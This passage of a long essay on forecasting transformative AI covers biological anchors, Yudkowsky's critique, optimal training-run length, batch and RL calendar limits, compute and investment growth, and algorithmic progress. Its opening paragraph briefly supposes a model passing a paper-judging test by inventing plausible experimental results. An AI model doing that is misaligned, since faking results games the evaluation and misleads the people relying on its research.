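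Even a model that perfectly imitates human papers might not do the research they describe. A judge who sees only a finished paper cannot check whether anyone ran the experiment, so a model could pass by inventing plausible results. An APS system also has to outperform the best humans, so matching ordinary human papers is not enough, though many fast copies working together might make up the difference. The Direct Approach is most convincing for work whose whole value is in the text, such as a proof or a computer program.

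### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay consists of imaginary dialogues with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010.

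Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains and computers use resources differently, so how much one uses is weak evidence of how much the other will use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. Compute has a similar problem, because the amount a task takes depends on the method, and nobody knows the method for building advanced AI. Researchers will also look for better methods long before a brute-force one becomes affordable. A forecast that assumes smooth algorithmic progress can't represent a discovery that changes what the compute is used for.

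Yudkowsky separately thought that Cotra's dates were too late. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and that Yudkowsky had made a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how the compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting bounds on timelines. Epoch AI similarly describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route, so the date when this becomes feasible could serve as a soft upper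 bound on when transformative AI arrives by any route.

Yudkowsky's essay anticipates and rejects this defence, arguing that an estimate with no real connection to the requirement could be too high or too low, so it can't serve as a bound. This seems too strong for the evolution anchor, since a search that used as much computation as evolution did would have a good chance of finding what evolution found. The objection applies better to the middle anchors, which receive most of the weight.

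By 2026 both sides had some results that supported them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that the anchors held up well and that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because the growth forecasts were too low. No new paradigm had overturned the scaling trends. Alexander also finds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result.

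*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the possibility of errors cancelling out does not defend the estimate. A rough estimate built from five factors, each off by about a factor of two, is usually within a factor of five of the truth, but only because every factor is roughly right. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematodes, and the post takes its inclusion as a sign that the process that produced the other anchors was also unsound. The post also counts reasoning at inference as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter disagreed, arguing that inference soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

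The errors cancel at the median, as the weights above show, but not in the low tail, which a forecast for the next few years depends on. Yudkowsky was right that the dates looked late, though so far this is mostly because existing methods improved quickly, not because a new one replaced them. The successor forecasts partly reflect his objection to relying on biology. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model whose compute requirement is based on the measured abilities of existing systems.

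### Where the example falls

The example gives three totals for a model with 10^13 parameters, depending on the horizon multiplier. The last two columns show the probability that each total would be enough, based on the bell curves that fit Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's figures.

| h | Training compute (FLOP) | Position among Cotra's anchors | Kokotajlo's 80% case | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
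| 1 | 1.2×10^28 | At the lifetime median | 34% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.2×10^29 | One OOM above the lifetime median | 40% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.2×10^31 | At the short-horizon median | 55% | 38% |

All three are at least thousands of times lower than Cotra's overall median of about 10^35. Most of the gap arises because the example uses a model with a thirtieth of the parameters Cotra assumed, and because even the largest h in the example means waiting only a few minutes for feedback.

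The comparison also assumes that a FLOP achieves as much in 2026 as in 2020, although the distributions are based on 2020 methods. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI, one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 700 in 2020. A run of 1.2×10^28 FLOP in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 8×10^30 FLOP in 2020, close to the short-horizon median. The chance that this is enough would rise to 54% in Kokotajlo's 80% case and 37% in Carlsmith's.

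The same correction means developers have already passed part of the range. MAI-Base-2's 2.4×10^25 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.7×10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, just above the median of the lifetime anchor, and the largest developers have probably gone further. About a third of the curve for Kokotajlo's case and a fifth of the curve for Carlsmith's are below that level. For Cotra's, the share is perhaps 5% to 10%, made up of half of the lifetime anchor and the low end of the short-horizon anchor.

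Transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, has not arrived. A forecaster should respond much as Cotra did to AlphaStar, by removing most of the probability below the amount of compute already used and scaling up the rest. If Carlsmith's curve described transformative AI, removing all the probability below MAI-Base-2's training compute would lower the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough from 65% to about 56%. Removing only part of it makes more sense, because a large enough run can still fail if developers haven't found the right training tasks.

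Alexander goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because METR finds that models already complete tasks lasting hours. But METR's time horizon is different from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. If a model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can complete tasks lasting hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

The capability of models trained with this much compute also matters, and it lowers the estimate. Cotra's framework placed the models of 2020 somewhat above bees and well below mice in capability. MAI-Thinking-1 took about 6×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, or about 4×10^27 in 2020 terms, which is still below the lifetime median, yet it can do expert-level mathematics and much professional programming. For APS systems, this second effect could easily be the larger one. Carlsmith's threshold for advanced capability is low,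 so a forecaster who thinks the best agents of 2026 already meet it in hacking or research should conclude that the compute requirement was near the bottom of all these distributions.

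## Working out how long a training run can last

Whatever the requirement turns out to be, a developer has to supply the compute within a training run, and the supply depends partly on how long the run lasts:

C = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

The example training run would take nine months on a million H100s at 50% utilisation, but real utilisation is often lower. When Epoch AI converts training compute into cost, it assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text. At 25%, the example run would take about a year and a half.

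A developer short of chips could run the ones it has for longer, but a competitor who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, may finish first or train a better model by the same date.

### The best length for a fixed deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, ask when a developer with a fixed budget should start a run that has to end on a given date. Suppose the developer chooses chips and methods on the first day and keeps them, while the useful computation a dollar can buy grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run of T years has to start T years before the deadline, when efficiency is lower by a factor of e^(−gT). The work it completes is therefore proportional to

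T × e^(−gT)

The slope of this expression is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is positive until T = 1/g and negative afterwards, so the best length is 1/g. If efficiency rises fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

The amount of work completed changes little around the best run length. At that growth rate, a twelve-month run has a quarter of the efficiency available at the deadline, while a six-month run has half but lasts half as long. Both complete the same amount of work, about 94% of the maximum, so a developer with some other reason to train for a year loses little by doing so. A two-year run completes only 47%.

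### Which kinds of progress count

The answer depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues worked through several cases, using growth rates from 2022 and earlier:

| What improves with waiting | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budget, adding new chips during the run | 3.6 years |
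| Chips, algorithms and budget, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Budgets were growing much faster than chips were improving, so the option of waiting for a larger budget makes the best run much shorter. That reason to wait disappears if the developer can add chips partway through, because new money can then go into a run that has already started. Algorithms are harder to change mid-run, and the last case, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, assumes that the developer fixes the training method on the first day. The best run is shorter here than in the case that counts only improvements in chips and algorithms, because chips bought late in the run still have to use the old method.

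Epoch AI has since updated the chips-and-algorithms case. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the limit is 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). Epoch AI leaves budgets out of this figure, reasoning that developers can add chips mid-run. But by the logic of the May 2026 case, budgets should still matter if the method is fixed. With the newer rates and budgets tripling each year, that formula gives about 6.6 months.

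Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so when runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

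### Whether developers choose this way

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 post from a mentorship programme involving Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the theory with 95 past training runs. The chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers traded time against hardware quality, the longer runs in any year should have used worse chips. That pattern appears only in 2016, for which the post has four runs. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, also reported that they don't plan around future hardware because they can't predict it well enough.

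Another objection in the post is that chips keep their value after a run ends, whereas the theory counts their full price as a cost of that one run. Epoch AI's later *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this objection. A developer who will use a cluster for years of experiments has much less reason to time the purchase around one model.

The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeds only the shortest of the limits, which the post puts at 5.4 months using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. The data are consistent with the other limits, but this is weak evidence for them because many theories would have predicted that nobody trained for longer than nine months. The data are also a weak test of what leading developers do now. Even when the post checks only its larger runs, it includes every run above 10^20 FLOP, and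 MAI-Base-2 used 240,000 times that much training compute.

The evidence about old chips barely affects the updated limit, because most of that limit comes from progress in algorithms. If chips didn't improve and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the best length for a training run would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. It matters much more whether a developer can adopt better algorithms without restarting the run.

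### Continuing instead of starting again

OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single run that began in June 2018 and ended ten months later. It included 180 days of training, and restarts and reversals took up the rest. About every two weeks, the team changed the network, the training process or the game, then converted the old parameters so that the new version played as well as the old one. The team called this surgery. It allowed OpenAI to move the program to a new release of the game eight days before the championship match, which would have been impossible if it had needed to train from scratch.

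Repeated surgery may also waste most of the compute used to train a model. OpenAI later trained a new agent from scratch with the final code, and it won 98% of its games against the original after about 20% as much training. Nobody could have done this at the outset, because the final code incorporated ten months of lessons.

Language-model developers often continue from an existing model too. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one. Where a run ends therefore depends partly on how it is defined. For a forecast, it makes sense to count all the compute that went into the final parameters, even if the developer released two or three products along the way. That total could exceed the compute from nine months of training.

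Developers have other reasons to keep runs short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions competitive product cycles, since a developer can't easily leave its best chips on one unfinished model while rivals release new ones. Long runs also get interrupted. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for OPT, a language model from Meta, whose team could not train on 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time before something needed repair. A bug discovered in month eight can waste all eight months of training. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, makes a related case for experimenting first to get the algorithm right before committing to a large run.

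### How far chips can replace time

If nine months is about the longest sensible run, a developer who needs more compute has to use more chips at once. For text prediction, this works well up to a point. The chips divide a batch of text, calculate how each part should change the parameters, and combine the results into one update. But the next batch can't start until that update is finished. With batches of 100 million tokens, for instance, the example would need two million updates in a row, each taking about 12 seconds.

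Larger batches mean fewer updates, with diminishing returns. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) found that the trade-off roughly follows

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of updates, E is the number of training examples, and S_min and E_min are the fewest of each that could reach the same performance. At the "critical batch size", training takes twice the minimum of both. With larger batches, a developer uses a lot of extra data and compute to save a few updates, and no batch size can bring the number of updates below S_min.

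*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data, so bigger runs can use bigger batches. The critical batch size also grows during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and enlarged them during training, which let them train a billion-parameter model in 43% fewer updates with no loss of quality.

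Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the scale at which these limits start to constrain training. In a three-month run with the technology of the time, utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 FLOP because chips spend too long moving data. Faster connections between machines could raise that threshold to about 10^30. At about 10^31, the unavoidable delays in each update make the run infeasible. The example run is close to the 10^28 threshold with h = 1 and past the 10^31 threshold with h = 1,000. The thresholds would be higher for a nine-month run because it fits three times as many updates.

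### When practice takes weeks

Calendar time also limits reinforcement learning on long tasks. Suppose each attempt at a task, or episode, takes 30 days and the developer has 240 days. If every update has to wait for episodes to finish, there is time for eight rounds. OpenAI Five, by comparison, processed a batch about every two seconds, or nearly eight million in 180 days.

More chips would let the developer run a thousand times as many episodes in each round, making each update more reliable, but there would still be eight rounds. Using four million H100s instead of one million would cut the example's pretraining from nine months to about ten weeks, but the practice would still take 240 days.

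The developer can get more updates by overlapping the episodes, starting new ones every few days with the latest version of the model. Each episode's results then come from an older version of the model than the one they update. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a 2026 talk, Taylor and Taylor of the company General Reasoning report that, in their experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. They warn that when episodes take weeks, the lag exceeds this and chips have to sit idle. With 30-day episodes, a limit of eight means one update every 3.75 days, beginning on day 30.

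| Schedule | Updates in 240 days | Longest chain of finished episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each round | 8 | 8 |
| Overlap, lag of 8 updates | about 56 | 8 |
| Overlap, lag of 64 updates | about 450 | 8 |

The lag of 64 comes from *COPC* (2026), whose method corrects for stale experience both when weighting it and when estimating how good each action was. The method's gains persisted at that lag. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports even greater tolerance of staleness for a different method, which tries random variations of the parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. On a simulated shopping site, accuracy fell only slightly even when every score was stale.

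Other results are less encouraging. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing more lag slows early learning. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a common algorithm without correcting for staleness. When they refreshed the version of the model that generated the attempts only once every S updates, the largest safe step size fell roughly as 1/S. Making eight times as many updates between refreshes therefore meant making each one about eight times smaller, which cancels most of the benefit.

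Even a perfect correction would not change the last column of the table. If a model learns from how a project ends that its early planning was bad, it can apply the lesson only to a project that starts afterwards. That can happen at most seven times in 240 days, however many projects run in parallel.

A developer can avoid waiting for an episode to end by training a second network, called a value model, to estimate partway through how well the episode will turn out. The main model then learns from changes in the estimate. OpenAI Five used this method, together with extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and its machines sent data about once a minute from games still in progress. But Taylor and Taylor point out that the main model inherits the value model's errors. For month-long projects those errors could be serious, because there would be few finished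 projects to correct them.

The limit depends on how long an episode takes the model, which can be far less than it takes a person. A model generating 100 tokens per second, compared with about five for a person, could do 30 days' worth of thinking in a day and a half, and 160 rounds would fit into the same run. Simulation can shorten episodes further. General Reasoning's KellyBench has agents bet on a year of football matches using historical data, so they don't have to wait for the matches to be played. But a system that must learn from laboratory experiments, construction projects or negotiations with people has to wait for them to happen.

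In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown of OpenAI called this kind of delay the strongest case for long timelines. Brown was concerned that it would slow research as well as training. If a model thinks for three weeks, its developers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before they can choose the next experiment. Brown gave drug discovery as an example of a field where the delay could be a bottleneck. Since then, agents have gone from working for hours to working for days or weeks, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026).

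Progress has not visibly slowed as a result. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that developers have fixed wasteful bugs and that models needed persistence more than intelligence. Some earlier models refused to start puzzles with hundreds of steps, although they could do any small part correctly. If models mostly lacked persistence, practice lasting hours may be enough to teach it, and few episodes would need to last 30 days. The calendar limit would delay an APS system only if it had to learn something that can't be learned except from the outcome of a long project.

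## Finding the year when enough compute is available

Since a developer gains little by stretching a run past about nine months, the largest runs can keep growing only if somebody pays for more chips or better ones. To turn a requirement into a date, a forecaster needs the size of the largest run today, S, and the factor g by which it grows each year. A requirement of R FLOP comes within reach after

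t = ln(R/S) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for leading language models since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2. (A longer run costs more, so the cost figure already includes the growth in run length.)

The starting point is uncertain because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. On trend, the record would be about 5×10^27 by the end of 2026. It would then reach the example's three totals in mid-2027 (1.2×10^28), at the end of 2028 (1.2×10^29) and in late 2031 (1.2×10^31). If no run has exceeded Grok 4 yet, each date is about 1.4 years later.

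### What a gigawatt delivers

A forecaster can check these dates against actual data centres. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For an H100, that is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its speed in the 16-bit arithmetic used in the earlier examples. Training with 8-bit numbers is faster but less precise, and developers can't always use them for the whole training run.

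The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends heavily on their age and design. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts for each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has 1.5 million on roughly one gigawatt. At 25% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range for pretraining, a site like Colossus 2 delivers in 10^7 seconds (just under four months)

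1.5×10^6 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.25 × 10^7 = 7.4×10^27 FLOP.

The table gives the number of one-gigawatt sites that would have to work together to finish each version of the example in that time.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites like Colossus 2, 8-bit | Sites like New Carlisle, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^28 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.2×10^29 | 16 | 76 |
| 1.2×10^31 | 1,600 | 7,600 |

Colossus 2 could therefore train the basic example in about six months if it did nothing else. But SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and its hardware may not all work as a single training cluster.

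A developer would need 10.7 million H100-equivalents to perform 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If growth continues at that rate from Hyperion onward, a large enough site would open in late 2028 and the run would finish in mid-2029, only half a year after the date from the training trend. This check gives no similar support to a run of 1.2×10^31 FLOP, which would need about 50 times as many H100-equivalents as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

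### Effective compute and the double count

Effective compute measures the supply of compute after adjusting for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that uses 10^28 FLOP in 2028 is equivalent to one that uses 9×10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

A forecaster can instead leave the supply unchanged and lower the requirement. A system that needs 9×10^28 FLOP with 2026 methods would need 10^28 FLOP with 2028 methods. Raising the supply and lowering the requirement account for the same gain, so anyone who does both counts the factor of 9 twice and gets 81. This error is easy to make when the requirement and the supply come from different reports. For instance, someone who has already converted a 2020 requirement into the FLOP needed with 2026 methods should count only progress after 2026.

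The way forecasters define compute can lead to the same mistake. Lu proposes measuring it by the work of a dense reference model and counting savings from sparse designs or low-precision arithmetic separately as efficiency. Most forecasters count only active parameters, so their figure for C already reflects the saving from a mixture of experts, and including that saving in algorithmic progress would count it twice.

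The dates below assume that the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 5×10^27 FLOP. The compute requirements are for 2026 methods. The 2.5-fold rate is the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute grows 5× a year | Same, with algorithms improving 3× | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Same, with algorithms improving 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
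| 1.2×10^28 | mid-2027 | spring 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 1.2×10^29 | end of 2028 | early 2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| 1.2×10^31 | late 2031 | late 2029 | mid-2035 | late 2030 |

For the smallest requirement the growth rates hardly matter. For the largest, they move the date by more than five years.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The direct way to measure progress is to find a new model that matches an older one in capability and compare their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a common scale of capability, and separately measures how much capability rises at a fixed compute budget. A forecaster who wants to lower a compute requirement needs to know how much less compute the same capability takes, which is the first of these measurements. Researchers can also fit a scaling law to many models at once, with a term for the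 year of publication.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects three estimates of efficiency gains that look similar. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. For image recognition, it halved every nine months. Falling prices for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science imply a 3.2-fold gain each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

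The margins of error are wide. For language models, the interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a gain of between 33-fold and 65,000-fold over the six years from 2020 to 2026. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of the spread comes from what each study measures. For example, studies of test scores include gains from reinforcement learning that studies of pretraining loss leave out.

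A deeper problem is that the gain from an algorithmic improvement may not be a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations from a small model one at a time. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and they judge that others in the literature contribute less than another factor of ten.

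They then compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. They extrapolate that the gap was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger scale. They estimate that these two changes make up 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

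On this account, much of what looks like steady invention comes from running a few inventions at ever larger scale. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline, and can look exponential compared with an LSTM but nonexistent compared with a transformer. The trained models had at most 29 million parameters, so the largest multiples are extrapolated far beyond the data. Still, the basic result fits an argument by Parker Whitfill, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that the 22,000-fold estimate conflates scale with efficiency and may be ten times too high. That correction would lower the average rate from about 2.5-fold a year to 2-fold.

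Company secrets add to the uncertainty. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic progress that developers share, during a period when frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But it finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. An outsider who knows only the shared methods could easily misjudge what the best developer can do.

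Threefold a year seems a fair central guess for leading developers while their compute is growing fast. It is much less reliable when compute grows slowly, because the gains that depend on scale would slow too.

### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report also had to forecast these growth rates, and Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecasts with what happened. John Crox made the comparison in 2025, when he used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. According to the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, an error of that size compounds to nearly three orders of magnitude.

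They were close on spending and the price of compute. They left out growth in run length, but their larger error was on algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year against Epoch AI's 200%. Without algorithmic progress, their forecast was for compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Crox's figures show 3.6-fold growth, 1.3 times the forecast, while the annual improvement factor for algorithms was 2.3 times the forecast. Epoch AI's current estimate of 5-fold growth in training compute is 1.8 times the forecast, so the newer data divide the error more evenly between compute and algorithms than Alexander does.

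Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers couldn't test changes directly on a system that didn't exist yet, as they could with image recognition.

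Alexander thinks this adjustment went the wrong way. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less compute, whereas there was more room for improvement at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who said the model should have used distributions for the growth rates instead of single values. This made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers.

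In August 2022, Cotra moved the median of her forecast from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar lists the corrections to compute prices in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. New chips were two to three times more powerful than Cotra's reference chips, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Together, these corrections lower the estimated price of compute by roughly a factor of ten. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025.

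That same year, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. About 31 superforecasters answered each of the questions that match Cotra's inputs.

| Input | Cotra (2022) | XPT superforecasters | Recent measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
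| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | about 7 months |
| Compute for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 to 9 months |

The forecasts are averages over decades and the measurements cover only recent years, so a long slowdown could still make the slower forecasts correct. But the superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost immediately. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and developers had already spent more than that when Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates for 2023. Many of the superforecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some used price data so old that they predicted future chips would cost more than existing ones.

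With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. The model with their inputs gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave a 3.75% chance, with transformative AI defined by world economic growth of more than 15% in one year. Most of that gap must come from doubts about the model itself, since it remains when the model uses their growth rates.

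### How long the growth can last

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if it grew 5-fold a year. A run that much larger than Grok 4's would take 1.5×10^30 FLOP and be very hard to pay for. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, an H100-equivalent will cost about a fifth as much in 2030, but a site that could finish the run in 8.6 months would still cost around $1.4 trillion.

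That is more than even the most aggressive of three scenarios that Epoch AI published in May 2025, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030. The median scenario has a $200 billion cluster. In the conservative one, progress is disappointing and investment levels off at $30 billion. At the 2030 price, $200 billion buys about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP. To reach that size from 5×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, runs would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, so the slower columns in the table of dates look more realistic for the rest of the decade.

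Developers are already straining to pay for compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors, who will want to see revenue keep growing.

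Chip supply sets another limit. The computing power of new AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. The bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training run grows 5-fold a year while chip output grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year. Training Grok 4 used less than 0.2% of the computation that all the AI chips sold through 2025 could do in a year at 25% utilisation. If the share doubles yearly from there, the largest run would take a tenth of the world's capacity by about 2031. Chip supply therefore leaves room for a few more years of fast growth, especially as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025.

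Power is a similarly large constraint. The $1.4 trillion run would need about 90 gigawatts of power if it used chips like those in Colossus 2, while AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts. The 2×10^29 run would need about 12 gigawatts. More efficient chips will lower both figures, and developers can spread a run over several sites, as they have already done on a smaller scale. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so outsiders can foresee most of the capacity for 2028 but very little of that for 2031.

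Up to this point, data is probably less of a constraint than money. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2×10^29 FLOP would require about 8×10^14 tokens. That is nearly three times the central estimate of public text, but within its 90% interval. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that the obstacles to continuing current trends in compute, power and data to 2030 could all probably be overcome, though it remains unclear whether anyone will think doing so is worth the price.

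In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment grows by only 20% a year after 2030, because nobody can build power plants and chip factories fast enough to support more. With chips still improving at 49% a year, compute would grow about 1.8-fold annually. A developer on this path would reach 1.2×10^31 FLOP around 2038 without better algorithms, or in late 2030 if algorithms improve threefold a year. Algorithmic progress is the least certain of these growth rates, and for large requirements it affects the date most.

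### Why the odds bunch before 2030

Some forecasters put an unusually large share of their probability on the years before about 2030, and lower odds on each later year. If the required compute could be almost anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on the factor by which developers increase compute that year, and that factor is unusually large now. Forecasters can therefore favor these years without any special reason to think the requirement is just above current levels.

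Under the bell curve that fits Carlsmith's figures, the chance that somebody has enough compute rises by about 9 percentage points a year if the largest run reaches 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 while algorithms improve threefold a year. In the 2030s, the chance rises by less than 4 points a year if compute grows 1.8-fold a year and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold. Both results assume that 5×10^27 FLOP with 2026 methods has turned out to be too little.

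Algorithmic progress would plausibly slow down along with compute growth, because some of the gains depend on scale and others have come from rapid hiring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in AI laboratories' headcount of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT. At that rate, a staff of 5,000 would pass a million in just over six years.

The bunching depends on these assumptions. A forecaster who is confident that the requirement is far above 10^33 FLOP, even with 2026 methods, should put little probability before 2030 and most of it long afterwards. One who expects AI to speed up its own research might expect no slowdown. The slowdown also may not come when expected, since it depends on how much companies choose to spend, which the XPT superforecasters badly underestimated.

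## Checking the estimate against measured task lengths

Every date so far depends on a compute requirement that nobody can observe, but forecasters can check these dates against the measured abilities of existing models. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Forecasters can use the current horizon and its doubling time to estimate when models will complete tasks that take a person a month.

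### How METR computes a time horizon

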